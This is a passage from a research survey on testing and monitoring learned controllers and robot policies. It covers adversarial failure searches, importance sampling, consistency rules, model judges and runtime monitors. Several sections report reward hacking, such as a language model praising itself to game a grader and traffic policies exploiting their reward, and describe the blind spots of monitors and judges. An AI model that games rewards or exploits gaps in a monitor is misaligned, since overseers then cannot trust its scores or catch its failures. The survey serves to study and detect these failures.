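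Collision avoidance systems also broadcast a record every time they instruct a pilot to manoeuvre, and regulators and researchers collect these records. The TCAS records showed that the alerting rules fitted badly with how controllers organise air traffic, and the designers of ACAS X used this finding to greatly reduce unwanted alerts.

### Learning from weaker versions of the controller

A search needs a signal to guide it, and sometimes there is no good measure of how close a run came to failure. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) instead uses the controller's failures from early in training, which are frequent and can show which situations are difficult.

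One of their two test systems was a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing. Each run began in a random pose and counted as a failure if the humanoid fell. During training, the researchers recorded each run's starting pose, stage of training and outcome, and they used these records to train a neural network to predict the chance of a fall from any pose. To test the trained humanoid, they drew a batch of random poses, ran only the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the humanoid fell.

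For the median of five humanoids, random testing took about 110,000 runs to find one fall, and guided testing took 33. A team that tested such a humanoid with 10,000 random runs would have had a 91 per cent chance of seeing no falls. Even with 300,000 random runs, about as many as training took, it would have had a 6.5 per cent chance of seeing none.

The saving in time was smaller but still large. Random testing took 77 hours on average to find a failure, while guided testing took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. In the second system, a simulated racing car that had to avoid the walls of randomly generated tracks, guided testing cut the median number of runs needed to find a failure from 1,000 to 5.

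The researchers also tried a simpler method, restarting the humanoid from every pose that had made it fall during training. This worked less well and needed a median of 10,000 runs to find a failure. One humanoid had learned to handle all of those poses but still fell from others. KataGo's repaired versions likewise handled known failures but still had others.

The method depends on weaker versions of a controller failing in ways related to the final one. Uesato and colleagues explain this with a simple case. Suppose the chance of failure is

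$$f(x, \theta) = g(x)\,h(\theta)$$

where $g$ is how difficult the starting situation $x$ is and $h$ is how failure-prone the version $\theta$ is. Then all versions find the same situations difficult, and the only thing that changes in training is how often they fail. A predictor can learn $g$ from the many failures of weak versions. It may estimate $h$ badly for the final version, but this doesn't matter, because the search only needs to know which situations are the riskiest.

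The assumption is reasonable for a humanoid that gradually gets better at balancing, but much less safe when a controller learns a new kind of behavior. For example, records of weaker *NetHack* agents would not have included the hallucination exploit. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is insufficient if the final failures look nothing like the earlier ones.

### Estimating how often failures occur

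Guided tests exaggerate the failure rate, since they concentrate on difficult situations. *Importance sampling* corrects for this. If testers make a situation a hundred times as common as it is in nature, they count each failure in it as a hundredth of a failure. When the $n$ test situations come from a distribution $q$ instead of the natural distribution $p$, the estimate is

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,C_i$$

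where $C_i$ is 1 if run $i$ failed and 0 if it did not.

Suppose one starting pose in a thousand is awkward, and the humanoid falls from one in a hundred awkward poses and from no others. Its failure probability is $10^{-5}$, so 10,000 random runs would probably show no falls. If testers instead start half of the 10,000 runs from awkward poses, they will see about 50 falls. This makes awkward poses 500 times as common as normal, so each fall counts as 1/500 of a fall. The weighted total is 0.1, and dividing it by 10,000 runs gives the correct probability of $10^{-5}$.

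Uesato and colleagues chose each pose with a probability proportional to its natural frequency times the square root of its predicted risk. If two poses are equally common, one with a predicted risk of 1 in 100 is therefore chosen ten times as often as one with a predicted risk of 1 in 10,000. If the predictions are right, this method gives the most precise estimate possible.

Estimating the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three, 95 per cent of the time, took 15,000 guided runs or 510,000 random ones. Guidance therefore cut the number of runs 34-fold, whereas it had made finding a single fall about 3,000 times quicker. The gain is smaller because an accurate estimate requires the test to cover all the weak spots that matter, not just one.

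The estimate is correct on average even if the predictor is poor, provided that the guided test can include every situation in which the controller can fail. However, a single test can still be far off. For example, the predictor might wrongly rate as harmless another one-in-a-thousand kind of pose, from which the humanoid falls one time in ten. The true failure probability would then be $1.1 \times 10^{-4}$. If the guided test includes such a pose only once in 100,000 runs, 99 per cent of 10,000-run tests will contain no such fall and will still give an estimate of about $10^{-5}$. The other 1 per cent will contain a fall with a weight of 100 and will give an estimate of about $10^{-2}$, which is far too high. A team that runs only one test will therefore almost certainly underestimate the risk by a factor of 11.

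Uesato and colleagues could rule this out for their humanoid because they also ran 20 million random episodes and compared the results. They recommend running a random test alongside the guided one, which at most doubles the amount of testing. This is a sensible precaution, but it helps only with failures common enough for the random test to find.

### Searches that keep finding the same failure

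Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) warn in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* that falsification tends to converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe. One failure is enough to prove that a controller is unsafe, but not enough for a team that wants to find everything wrong with it.

They demonstrate the problem on a pendulum that a controller has to keep upright while random forces push it. The pendulum can fall left or right. One of the methods they tested, the *cross-entropy method*, simulates a batch of runs, shifts its disturbances towards those of the runs that came closest to failing, and repeats. If runs on one side happen to come slightly closer to failing in the first batch, the next batch contains more falls on that side, and falls on the other side soon disappear. In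 their experiment, the method ended up pushing the pendulum in only one direction.

The method's estimates of the failure probability were on average 54 per cent too low, about what one would expect if it missed one of two similar kinds of fall. Yet its results varied less across the ten repeats of the experiment than those of any other method tested. Another team using the same procedure would therefore have found the same failure and reached nearly the same wrong estimate. Agreement between repeats is useful, but it doesn't show how much a search misses, which has to be measured separately.

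Delecki and colleagues' method chooses its disturbances according to the current state, so it can push a pendulum in the direction it is already leaning. A neural network makes the choice at each step and learns from runs that are increasingly close to failing. With 50,000 runs, the average error was 6 per cent or less on each of four simulated systems, including the automatic system that pulls an F-16 fighter out of a dive. For the F-16, the search found that misreporting the aircraft's roll angle just beforehand delays the pull-up long enough to cause a crash.

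Dawson and Fan (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to breaking things*, deliberately look for a varied set of failures. They give each set of conditions $y$ a weight of

$$p_0(y)\,e^{J(y)}$$

where $p_0(y)$ is how plausible the conditions are and $J(y)$ is how badly the system performs in them. They then draw many samples in proportion to this weight. An ordinary optimiser climbs the nearest hill and stays at the top, whereas their sampler sometimes accepts a step downhill and can cross to another hill.

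Dawson and Fan's program alternates between sampling failures and changing the design to withstand them. They compared it with two alternatives, one that improved the design against random conditions and one that improved it against failures found by an ordinary optimiser. They then tested every finished design in 100,000 random conditions. For a group of drones flying in wind and for an electricity grid, both alternatives appeared to have fixed every failure they predicted, but the random tests showed a long tail of remaining failures.

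The sampler predicted the worst performance much more accurately. It works fastest with a simulator that can calculate how a small change in conditions affects the outcome, but this calculation is difficult when objects collide or slip.

### Robot arms

For learned robot arms, it is also hard to decide what the adversary should control. A pilot's manoeuvre can be described by a few numbers, but a kitchen can differ from the training kitchen in the lighting, the tablecloth, the shape of the bottle and many other ways.

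*RoboMD* (Sagar, Duan and colleagues, 2024) searches for failures among descriptions of scenes. It first runs a robot arm under a limited set of variations, such as different object colours and lighting, and records whether the arm succeeds. It then trains a network to convert each scene's image and a short text into 512 numbers, so that scenes with the same outcome lie close together. A reinforcement learning agent moves around in this space and earns rewards for reaching places near known failures. This stage needs very few resources because the robot does not move.

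The program's results are predictions. It assumes that a new scene will turn out like the nearest scene already tried, and somebody still has to run the arm to find out whether it does. Some points in the space do not correspond to any scene that could physically exist.

The predictions are fairly good. Given one scene where the arm succeeded and one where it failed, the program ranked the failure as riskier 81 per cent of the time, averaged over three tasks. The best general-purpose model in the comparison, GPT-4o given five examples, scored 54 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its score is weak evidence about current models. On 21 variations absent from its training, the program was right 61 to 80 per cent of the time, depending on the task.

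Sagar and colleagues also retrained an arm on the failures that the program ranked highest, and its accuracy rose from 68 to 93 per cent. Retraining on all the known failures took about seven times as much data and reached only 85 per cent. This suggests that engineers can use a search to decide which failures to repair first. The Go experiments suggest that running a new search on the retrained arm would be a harder test.

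A later revision of the paper covers newer policies, including GR00T and SmolVLA, both from 2025. On a fixed list of variations, it reports two failure modes for each of these two and six for one of the older policies. The newer policies may well be more robust, but the number of failure modes found depends heavily on which variations are listed, and models of the same general type did very badly on LIBERO-PRO.

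### Errors in the simulator

A simulator can produce failures that would not happen in reality, and an adversarial search is good at finding them, just as Feldt's evolved controllers found the overflow in his landing simulator. In a mild case, Lee and colleagues' simulator left out the early warnings that make pilots aware of nearby traffic, so it made sudden manoeuvres towards another aircraft look more likely than they are.

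Engineers can usually detect a false failure by examining it or reproducing it on hardware. Dawson and Fan, for example, had a real robot arm push a bottle. The original policy knocked it over and the repaired one did not.

The opposite error, where the simulator leaves out whatever causes a failure, is worse because the search will not find that failure and there is nothing to reproduce. Dawson and Fan state this limit and suggest using simulation to catch some failures early and make later hardware tests cheaper. More computing power doesn't help, because a longer search still covers only what the simulator includes.

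### Assumptions about what to vary

Even in a perfect simulator, a search can vary only what its designers let it change. Uesato and colleagues varied only the humanoid's starting pose, so their search could not have found falls caused by a push. Sagar and colleagues chose their first variations from experience of what tends to cause problems for robot arms. This is an efficient way to start, but the testers' expectations then shape the rest of the search.

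In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) trade breadth for thoroughness. They tested a neural network that finds the runway in camera images for an autonomous cargo aircraft, varying the angle of approach and the distance to the runway. With only two variables, their program can map the whole space. It fits a statistical model to the results so far, then picks new points where the model is uncertain, along the predicted edge between success and failure, and inside the predicted failure region. The map can be used for all three tasks that Corso and colleagues describe, and the company developing the aircraft has used the method to support its application for FAA certification.

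Even a complete map doesn't show whether the network will miss a runway because of snow or fresh paint. Testers can add variables for these, but each one makes the space larger and harder to cover, and somebody has to think of it first. A search could easily have found the robotaxi's crash into the articulated bus if the simulator had contained a bus that bends in the middle, but varying the speed, colour and position of rigid buses would not have found it.

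Recorded data can reduce this dependence on imagination. The designers of ACAS X built their traffic models from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States, so the models reflect how pilots fly, including habits that no engineer would have listed. New kinds of aircraft have no such records, and Katz and colleagues say that designers must rely on expert judgement instead.

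## How can a test recognise a kind of failure nobody defined?

An automated search needs a written failure criterion, so a search guided by a collision rule would discard a run in which a robotaxi blocks a fire engine without touching it. Learned searches have the same limit. In *Failures Are Fated, But Can Be Faded*, Sagar, Taparia and Senanayake (2024) train a program to find failures of image and text models. They define a failure as a large gap in score between the model's output and an output that a person specified.

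A test needs an *oracle*, a way to decide whether a result is correct. For many programs nobody can write one, which software testers call the *oracle problem*. For robot arms, testers usually check only how a run ends. Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots*, describe a pick-up task that counts as a success if the arm holds the object at least 2 cm up for five consecutive frames, so an arm that knocks over a glass on the way still passes. An oracle is also hard to write for driving, because a detailed specification would essentially have to recreate the logic of a human driver (*DeepTest*, 2017).

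### Consistency rules

*Metamorphic testing* checks how two of a program's outputs relate, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct value of either. *DeepRoad* (2018) illustrates this with the sine function. A tester who doesn't know the sine of 1.234 still knows that the sine of −1.234 must be its negative, so a program that breaks this rule has a bug.

For a steering policy $\pi$ and a road image $x$, a similar rule is

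$$\pi(\text{mirror}(x)) = -\pi(x)$$

If the policy steers 8 degrees left on the original image and 3 degrees right on its mirror image, the tester can tell that at least one of the angles is wrong without knowing the correct one. The rule needs some tolerance because a mirrored British road has traffic on the right and unreadable signs, and because small differences in steering are harmless. *DeepTest* sets its tolerance by the policy's errors on the original images, which unfortunately allows more inconsistency in a less accurate policy.

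A policy that always steers straight ahead satisfies the mirror rule, even though it cannot follow a bend. *MarMot* (2023) warns that satisfying such a rule does not guarantee correct behaviour.

Valle and colleagues applied five rules to five policies that control simulated robot arms from camera images and a written instruction. Under these rules, the arm's path should stay about the same when testers replace a verb with a synonym, change the lighting or add an irrelevant object, but it should change when they negate the instruction or move the target. They started from 1,864 runs that had passed the end-state check, made five variants of each, and compared the paths. The table shows how many of the 9,320 variants each method flagged, depending on the distance threshold.

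| Threshold | End-state check only | Consistency rule only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 640 | 3,527 | 3,655 |
| 0.2 m | 1,776 | 1,991 | 2,519 |
| 0.3 m | 2,877 | 882 | 1,418 |

The rules flagged 77, 48 and 25 per cent of the variants at the three thresholds. These rates are little guide to how many faults the policies have, because the researchers had set the thresholds near the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the distances in a preliminary analysis. The rule about irrelevant objects flagged the most variants, but the added object stood only 10 cm from the target, and a sound policy might reasonably move the arm along a different path to avoid it.

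Two experts described the failures in a sample of 192 flagged runs. The end-state check mostly caught unfinished tasks, while the consistency rules also caught collisions, unstable movements and needlessly long paths. None of the five rules mentions collisions, so the test found a kind of failure that its criterion did not describe.

Somebody still has to think of the rules, and the rules can be wrong. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) includes a rule that a car avoiding an obstacle should not change its steering when testers add other road users. A good driver would break that rule if the new road user were a cyclist in the gap ahead. *AutoMT* (2025) uses language models to derive rules from traffic law, and experts then check the rules. This saves work, but the rules will omit any harm that traffic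 law doesn't cover.

### Comparing two policies

Testers can also give two policies the same recorded situations and look at where their actions differ. Suppose an old and a new braking policy agree closely on 9,950 of 10,000 recorded decisions. People then need to examine only the other 50, and nobody has to define a failure beforehand.

A recording can be used to compare the two policies only one decision at a time. If the new policy brakes harder than the old one did, the car would end up in a different place, and the next recorded image would not show what its camera would see there. Detecting errors that build up over a run therefore requires a simulator. Many of the differences will also be intended improvements, and the comparison misses faults that both policies share.

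Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tried to detect policies that exploit a faulty reward by comparison. In one of their simulations, a program controlled some of the cars where a road joins a highway, and its reward was the average speed of traffic. Larger networks learned to hold their own cars still so that the others could go faster. Average speed rose, but so did average journey time, which the designers cared about. In several cases the behaviour changed abruptly as the policies became more capable, so a trend fitted to weaker policies would not have predicted the change.

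Their detectors received a trusted policy and an unknown one, and measured how far apart the two policies' action probabilities were. One such measure is the *Hellinger distance*,

$$H = \sqrt{1 - \sum_a \sqrt{p(a)\,q(a)}}$$

where $p(a)$ and $q(a)$ are the probabilities that the two policies give to action $a$. It is 0 for identical policies and 1 for policies that never choose the same action. If the trusted policy brakes with a probability of 0.9 and the unknown one with 0.4, the distance is about 0.39.

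The results were mixed, and every detector had an AUROC below 60 per cent on at least one task. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen bad case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing scores 50 per cent. The low scores are not very surprising, since a policy can differ from a trusted one by being better or worse. The method also needs a policy that people already trust, which may not exist for a new task.

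Later work on detecting exploited rewards has focused on language models, and many of the detectors use transcripts or training logs instead of comparing action probabilities.

### Watching a second measure

If the score used in training rises while an independent measure of quality falls, the policy is probably exploiting the score. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, created this situation deliberately. They trained a small language model on scores from a larger one, and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had some irrelevant feature, such as self-praise. They also recorded the score without the bonus.

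In six of eight runs, the training score kept climbing while the clean score fell or levelled off. The model that learned to praise itself scored 36.1 on a test of health questions, down from 42.8 before any training. Training without the bonus produced a score of 47.4. In the other two runs, the model never discovered the bonus.

The researchers then hid the clean score and tested whether several detectors could tell from the logs when the exploitation had begun. The best was a language-model agent that compared early answers with late ones, formed a guess about what had changed and tested it. It detected all six cases and was off by 20 training steps on average. Two simpler monitors, which judged each step separately, missed three of the six, and giving one of them the training score did not help. An answer that praises itself can look fine on its own, and the problem shows only when most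 answers do it. But each run had a single planted flaw, and real scores tend to have several.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when a rising score hides a decline. Let $p$ be the share of runs that an automatic check accepts and $q$ the share of accepted runs that are actually wrong. The share of correct runs is $p(1-q)$, and it falls whenever

$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p$$

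where the dots mean rates of change during training. If acceptance rises from 60 to 80 per cent while $q$ rises from 10 to 40 per cent, correct runs fall from 54 to 48 per cent. Anyone watching only the acceptance rate would see excellent progress.

The second measure has to be one that the failure affects. The fall rate, for example, did not reveal the jammed waist in Bora's humanoid.

### Flagging unusual behaviour

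A program can learn what normal runs look like and flag the ones that differ, a more formal version of Feldt's suspicion of scores that were too good. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, include a detector that estimates how probable each action is given the two before it. It then calculates the *perplexity* of the run,

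$$2^{-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log_2 P(a_i \mid a_{i-2},\, a_{i-1})}$$

A run's perplexity is 2 if every action had a probability of 1/2, and 16 if every action had a probability of 1/16. The detector flags runs whose perplexity is more than two standard deviations above the mean.

The unusualness detector and five others together found 82 per cent of the exploits that experts had labelled, and 78 per cent of their alarms were correct. But some of the others compare the reward with the true objective, and there may be no measure of that objective when nobody has defined the failure. The combined figures are therefore a poor guide to how well the unusualness detector works alone.

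Unusual runs are often harmless, and a failure present since the first recorded run counts as normal. But scoring runs by how unusual they are helps people choose which ones to look at, takes little effort, and doesn't require designers to anticipate many kinds of failure. Engineers can also calculate these scores while a controller is operating.

### Sorting failures into classes

A fleet can produce more odd runs than people have time to watch. If a program sorts 10,000 of them into 50 groups, reviewers can watch five from each group, or 250 in total. Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, show that current models can do this fairly well. Their method has three steps:

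1. A program selects frames before and after the failure, skipping those that look much like the last one selected. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, then explains in words what went wrong.
2. A language model groups the explanations several times, using differently worded prompts, and merges the results into one list of failure classes.
3. The language model assigns each run to a class and sets aside any run that fits none.

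The model explained robot-arm failures in kitchen tasks that experts had already labelled. Its explanation agreed with the experts' in 76 per cent of 100 simulated runs but only 57 per cent of 30 real ones. Another language model judged the agreement, so these figures have some error.

The classes were better than the individual explanations. The final list covered all eight of the experts' classes, while single attempts at grouping averaged 0.90 out of 1 for coverage. Errors in a few explanations matter less when many runs share a cause, but one wrong explanation could hide a class that has only one run.

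Gupta and colleagues also applied the method to 1,500 dashcam videos of crashes and near misses by human drivers, and to the collisions of a simulated robot in an office. Among the robot's collisions, the method found classes such as thin protruding objects and featureless walls. A vision-language model predicted failures better when given these classes. *F1* in the table combines precision and recall, with a perfect score of 100.

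| Test | F1 without the classes | F1 with them | Average warning without | Average warning with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, familiar dataset | 54.1 | 71.4 | 0.47 s | 0.61 s |
| Driving, another dataset | 69.6 | 77.9 | | |
| Office robot, familiar building | 67.4 | 77.2 | 0.76 s | 1.21 s |
| Office robot, another building | 40.5 | 50.0 | | |

The classes also helped to fix the failures. Collecting 40,000 extra training samples in the places they identified cut the robot's failure rate from 46 to 18 per cent, while collecting the same number from all over the building cut it only to 34 per cent.

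The method received only runs that someone had already marked as failures. It can therefore reveal a new class of collision, but it would never receive a video of a robotaxi stopped in front of a fire engine. Feeding it unusual runs, or runs on which two policies disagreed, would partly solve this.

### Using a model to judge runs

Vision-language models can also judge runs directly. They are attractive because they can apply criteria too broad for a simulator to evaluate, such as whether the robot did what was asked.

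*VISOR* (Saurabh, Valle and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,032 videos of simulated robot arms, half of them showing successful attempts. Four open models approved every video in a pilot test, so the full study used only GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The error rates below are calculated from the study's reported precision and recall.

| Task | GPT-4.1: failures passed | GPT-4.1: successes rejected | Gemini: failures passed | Gemini: successes rejected |
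|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move one object near another | 5% | 75% | 57% | 27% |
| Pick up | 16% | 46% | 54% | 16% |
| Put in | 2% | 26% | 18% | 35% |
| Put on | 3% | 25% | 42% | 13% |

The models often passed runs in which the arm almost finished the task or handled the wrong object, such as a Coca-Cola can instead of a Pepsi can. When asked about the quality of a run, they tended to miss slight collisions and brief losses of control. Their confidence was little help in finding the errors. Gemini's average confidence in its pass or fail verdicts was at least 99.99 per cent on every task.

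Newer models probably do better, but they still make many errors in published tests. *OSCAR* (2026) reports that GPT-5 agreed with people on 78 of 100 real robot videos, catching 90 per cent of the failures but wrongly labelling 34 per cent of the successes as failures. That may be accurate enough for comparing two policies, but it is much less useful for finding rare failures. If 100 runs in 100,000 fail, a model with these error rates would flag 90 of them along with about 34,000 successful runs.

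A judge trained for the task can balance accepting successes and rejecting failures better than an off-the-shelf model. *Keep or Roll Back?* (2026), which studies how to decide whether a retrained robot policy should replace the old one, reports a trained classifier that recognised every success and wrongly passed 11 per cent of failures. An off-the-shelf model, Qwen3-VL-32B, wrongly passed 8 per cent of failures but recognised only 69 per cent of successes.

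For software agents, the transcript takes the place of the video. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) gave six inexpensive language models about 5,000 transcripts and asked whether each showed reward hacking. The best model had an AUROC of 0.962. Long transcripts of agents using tools are the most similar to a controller running in a closed loop. On these, accuracy fell by 11 to 16 percentage points for the four strongest models with complete results, and the share of hacks they caught fell by 25 to 28 points. The prompt did not tell the models which kind of hack to expect, so the results are encouraging for detecting failures that nobody has listed.

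Whether a judge shares the designers' blind spots matters more than its average error. If designers overlook 20 per cent of failure classes and a judge overlooks 10 per cent, both overlook 2 per cent if their errors are independent, but up to 10 per cent if they are not. There are good reasons to expect some overlap:

- Designers write the judge's question. A model that has to say only if the arm picked up the apple has no reason to mention the broken glass.
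- Many robot policies are extensions of vision-language models, so the policy and its judge may confuse the same two cans.
- Training can select for failures that the judge misses. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026), a robot learned to place objects on a tray. With training, it less often left an object hovering above the tray, but the judge passed a larger share of the hovers that remained.

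None of these studies measures how much a judge's errors overlap with its designers' errors. *FailBench* (2026), which compares 13 failure detectors on 2,197 robot attempts, notes that some earlier work didn't even measure the judge's error separately from the whole test's error.

### Which methods need less foresight

The incidents in which robotaxis obstructed fire crews in San Francisco are a good test case for these methods. Nobody has run the methods on these incidents, so the answers in the table are judgements.

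| Method | What people have to supply | Would it have flagged the blocked fire crews? |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency rule | The rule | Only with a rule about emergency vehicles |
| Comparison | A trusted or older policy | Only if that policy would have moved |
| Second measure | Something the harm affects | Yes, with fire crews' travel times |
| Unusual behaviour | A record of normal runs | Perhaps the first time, but not once such stops were common |
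| Sorting into classes | Runs already marked as failures or odd | Only if someone had marked the stop |
| Model as judge | A question and a view of the scene | Possibly, with a broad question and the fire engine in view |

Moya and colleagues prove a result that explains much of this pattern. Suppose a monitor is given a full record of training, including every run and every verdict of the automatic check, but no other information about which runs are correct. The record would be the same whether all the accepted runs were correct or some were exploits, because true correctness never influences it. The monitor must therefore raise the alarm equally often in both cases. If it detects 80 per cent of exploited checks, it also raises a false alarm for 80 per cent of sound ones.

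The proof concerns language models trained against a fixed check that never rejects a correct answer, but the same reasoning applies to a robotaxi and a collision check. More logging doesn't help, but an *audit*, in which someone establishes whether particular accepted runs were really correct, does. In the experiments, a correction based on auditing only some of the runs led to fewer accepted errors and more correct answers. The agent that found exploits in training logs doesn't contradict the proof, because it judged answers by its own standard.

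Consistency rules and the sorting of marked failures therefore mostly shift the need for foresight to whoever writes the rules or marks the runs. Rules still reduce this need somewhat, because one rule can expose several kinds of failure. Comparison and the flagging of unusual runs also reduce it, but only for failures that change the controller's behaviour. Independent measures, broad questions to a model and audits by people can also reveal a failure present from the start, provided they draw on information that the original criterion did not include.

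For a team with limited time, it makes sense to let the automatic methods choose most of the runs that people watch and to pick the rest at random.

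## What can a monitor detect while the controller is running?

A runtime monitor watches a controller during a run, when there may still be time to prevent harm, whereas engineers use searches to test it before release and review recorded runs afterwards. Monitors for robot arms have caught many failures they had no examples of. They do worst when the controller does the wrong thing smoothly and confidently. Where failures are rare, nearly all their alarms are false.

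### Signal, score, threshold and response

A monitor for an arm that folds towels might take the current camera image as its *signal* and calculate a *score* that measures how much the image differs from those in successful runs. When the score exceeds a *threshold*, the monitor raises an alarm and triggers a *response*, such as freezing the arm until a person arrives.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) groups monitoring with other mechanisms that operate around a policy without changing it. Engineers can therefore add a monitor to a policy even if nobody can interpret its weights.

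### The Simplex arrangement

Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s. It combines a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can verify, a simple controller that engineers trust, and a switch between them. The switch monitors the plant and transfers control to the simple controller before the plant reaches a state in which that controller could no longer keep it safe.

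For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the simple controller could be full braking. Let $d$ be the distance to the obstacle, $v$ the speed, $a$ the deceleration under full braking, and $\Delta$ the time between decisions. The switch has to assume that the learned controller will accelerate as hard as it can, at a rate $b$, until the next decision. It can leave the learned controller in charge only if

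$$d > v\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}b\Delta^2 + \frac{(v + b\Delta)^2}{2a}$$

At 20 metres per second, with $a = 8$, $b = 3$ and a decision every tenth of a second, the right-hand side is about 28 metres. If the car gets closer than that, the switch brakes.

The switch works even if nobody anticipated the reason the learned controller failed to brake, as long as the distance it uses is correct. The robotaxi that hit the articulated bus had discarded the back half of the bus from its tracking, and a switch that used the same tracking would have braked too late.

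Simplex also needs a safe fallback and a boundary that engineers can calculate. No formula gives the states from which a towel-folding arm can still make a good fold, so researchers look for signals that tend to change when a policy is about to fail.

### Setting a threshold from successful runs

The usual way to choose the threshold is *conformal prediction*. In its simplest form, engineers record 19 successful runs, note the highest score in each, and set the threshold at the highest of the 19. If the next successful run takes place under the same conditions, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the highest score. The new run therefore has at most a 1 in 20 chance of causing a false alarm. More generally, with $n$ calibration runs and the threshold at the $k$-th highest peak,

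$$P(\text{alarm during a successful run}) \le \frac{k}{n+1}$$

The guaranteed bound on the false-alarm rate can't be lower than $1/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of successful runs used for calibration. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, calibrated a monitor for a real robot on ten successful runs, so the lowest bound it could guarantee was about 9 per cent.

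Scores also change during a normal run, for example when the gripper closes. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) therefore vary the threshold over time. At each moment, the threshold is the average score of successful runs plus a margin. They choose the margins so that a new successful run has, say, a 95 per cent chance of staying below the threshold throughout.

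The guarantee is attractive because it requires no assumptions about how the policy or the score works. But it covers only successful runs under the same conditions as the calibration runs, so it does not ensure that the monitor detects any failures. A monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies it, as does one that raises an alarm in a random 5 per cent of runs and therefore catches 5 per cent of failures.

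The experiments below use three measures. The *detection rate* is the share of failed runs in which the monitor raises an alarm at any point. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of successful runs in which it does so. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs without an alarm, so a monitor that always or never raises an alarm scores 50 per cent.

### Unfamiliar inputs

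A policy is more likely to fail in situations unlike its training data. One way to measure unfamiliarity is *random network distillation* (RND), which uses two neural networks. Engineers give the first network, $g$, random weights and never train it. They train the second, $f$, to reproduce the outputs of $g$ on observations from successful runs. The score for a new observation $o$ is

$$s(o) = \lVert f(o) - g(o) \rVert$$

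The networks agree on familiar observations. On unfamiliar ones, $f$ has had no practice, so the difference is usually larger.

Xu and colleagues used their FAIL-Detect framework to compare nine scores that need no examples of failure. They tested the scores on four simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. The most consistent score was logpZO, which estimates how probable an observation is, given those in successful runs. The best score in each setting had an average balanced accuracy of about 76 per cent in simulation and 74 per cent on the robots. These figures slightly overstate the accuracy an engineer could expect, because the engineer would have to choose a score before seeing the results.

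The main problem with monitors that compare observations with familiar ones is that a policy can often handle unfamiliar situations. Agia and colleagues changed the dimensions of a box that two simulated robots had to close, and the policy still succeeded in 41 per cent of runs. Three such monitors raised a false alarm in every successful run.

Xu and colleagues had similar trouble when they crumpled the towel and put a blue spatula beside it, or swapped the cleaning towel for a green one. Some monitors, using thresholds from ordinary runs, flagged most of these runs as failures. The researchers point out that many of the successful runs under these conditions were slow and jerky, and perhaps deserved an alarm. Calibrating separate thresholds on successful runs from each new setting helped, but engineers can't do this for a change they have not anticipated.

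### Plans that change from moment to moment

Many robot policies plan a series of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again, so successive plans overlap in time. If the plans repeatedly give very different movements for the same moment, the policy is probably failing or about to fail.

A sound policy may still have two good plans, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, and may pick between them at random. Agia and colleagues' method, STAC, therefore generates a batch of plans at each step. Let $P_i$ be the distribution of plans at step $i$ for the period that overlaps with the next plan, and $Q_i$ the distribution for the same period one step later. The score adds up the statistical distances between them:

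$$\eta = \sum_i D(P_i, Q_i)$$

In the box task, where most failures were erratic, STAC caught 99 per cent of them with a false-alarm rate of 6 per cent. It caught only 44 per cent of failures in other tests, where the policy usually failed while acting consistently.

Generating so many plans takes time. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) measured 67 milliseconds per decision for a policy alone and 224 with STAC. In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) warn that extra delay can itself disturb the closed loop and push the robot into unfamiliar states. Their version, which takes less computation, compares a single plan with the next and divides the difference by the robot's speed, because the same mismatch matters more in slow, precise work.

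*ActProbe* (2026) concludes that measuring the plans' consistency and the size of the planned movements is enough to detect failures. STAC's 44 per cent is a reason to doubt that this is enough for every kind of failure.

### A model that watches for progress

To catch consistent failures, Agia and colleagues added a vision-language model that assesses whether the robot is making progress, based on the video so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. The combined system, Sentinel, raises an alarm if either STAC or the vision-language model does. Where STAC had caught 44 per cent of failures, Sentinel caught 93 per cent, with a 7 per cent increase in the false-alarm rate.

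Sentinel also monitored a real robot pushing a chair, in ten failed and ten successful runs. STAC caught eight failures, the model caught nine, and together they caught all ten with one false alarm. This is encouraging, but with only ten failures, the true detection rate could be as low as 74 per cent.

GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to respond, which Agia and colleagues consider acceptable because a robot that has stalled or drifted off course rarely needs to be stopped at once. Speed matters more if the model is the only monitor. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a small vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, which took 2.3 seconds per step and reached a balanced accuracy of 71 per cent. Their own monitor, which reads the policy's internal activations, took a thousandth of a second and reached 84 per cent. A larger vision-language model might be more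 accurate but would probably be slower.

### The policy's internal activations

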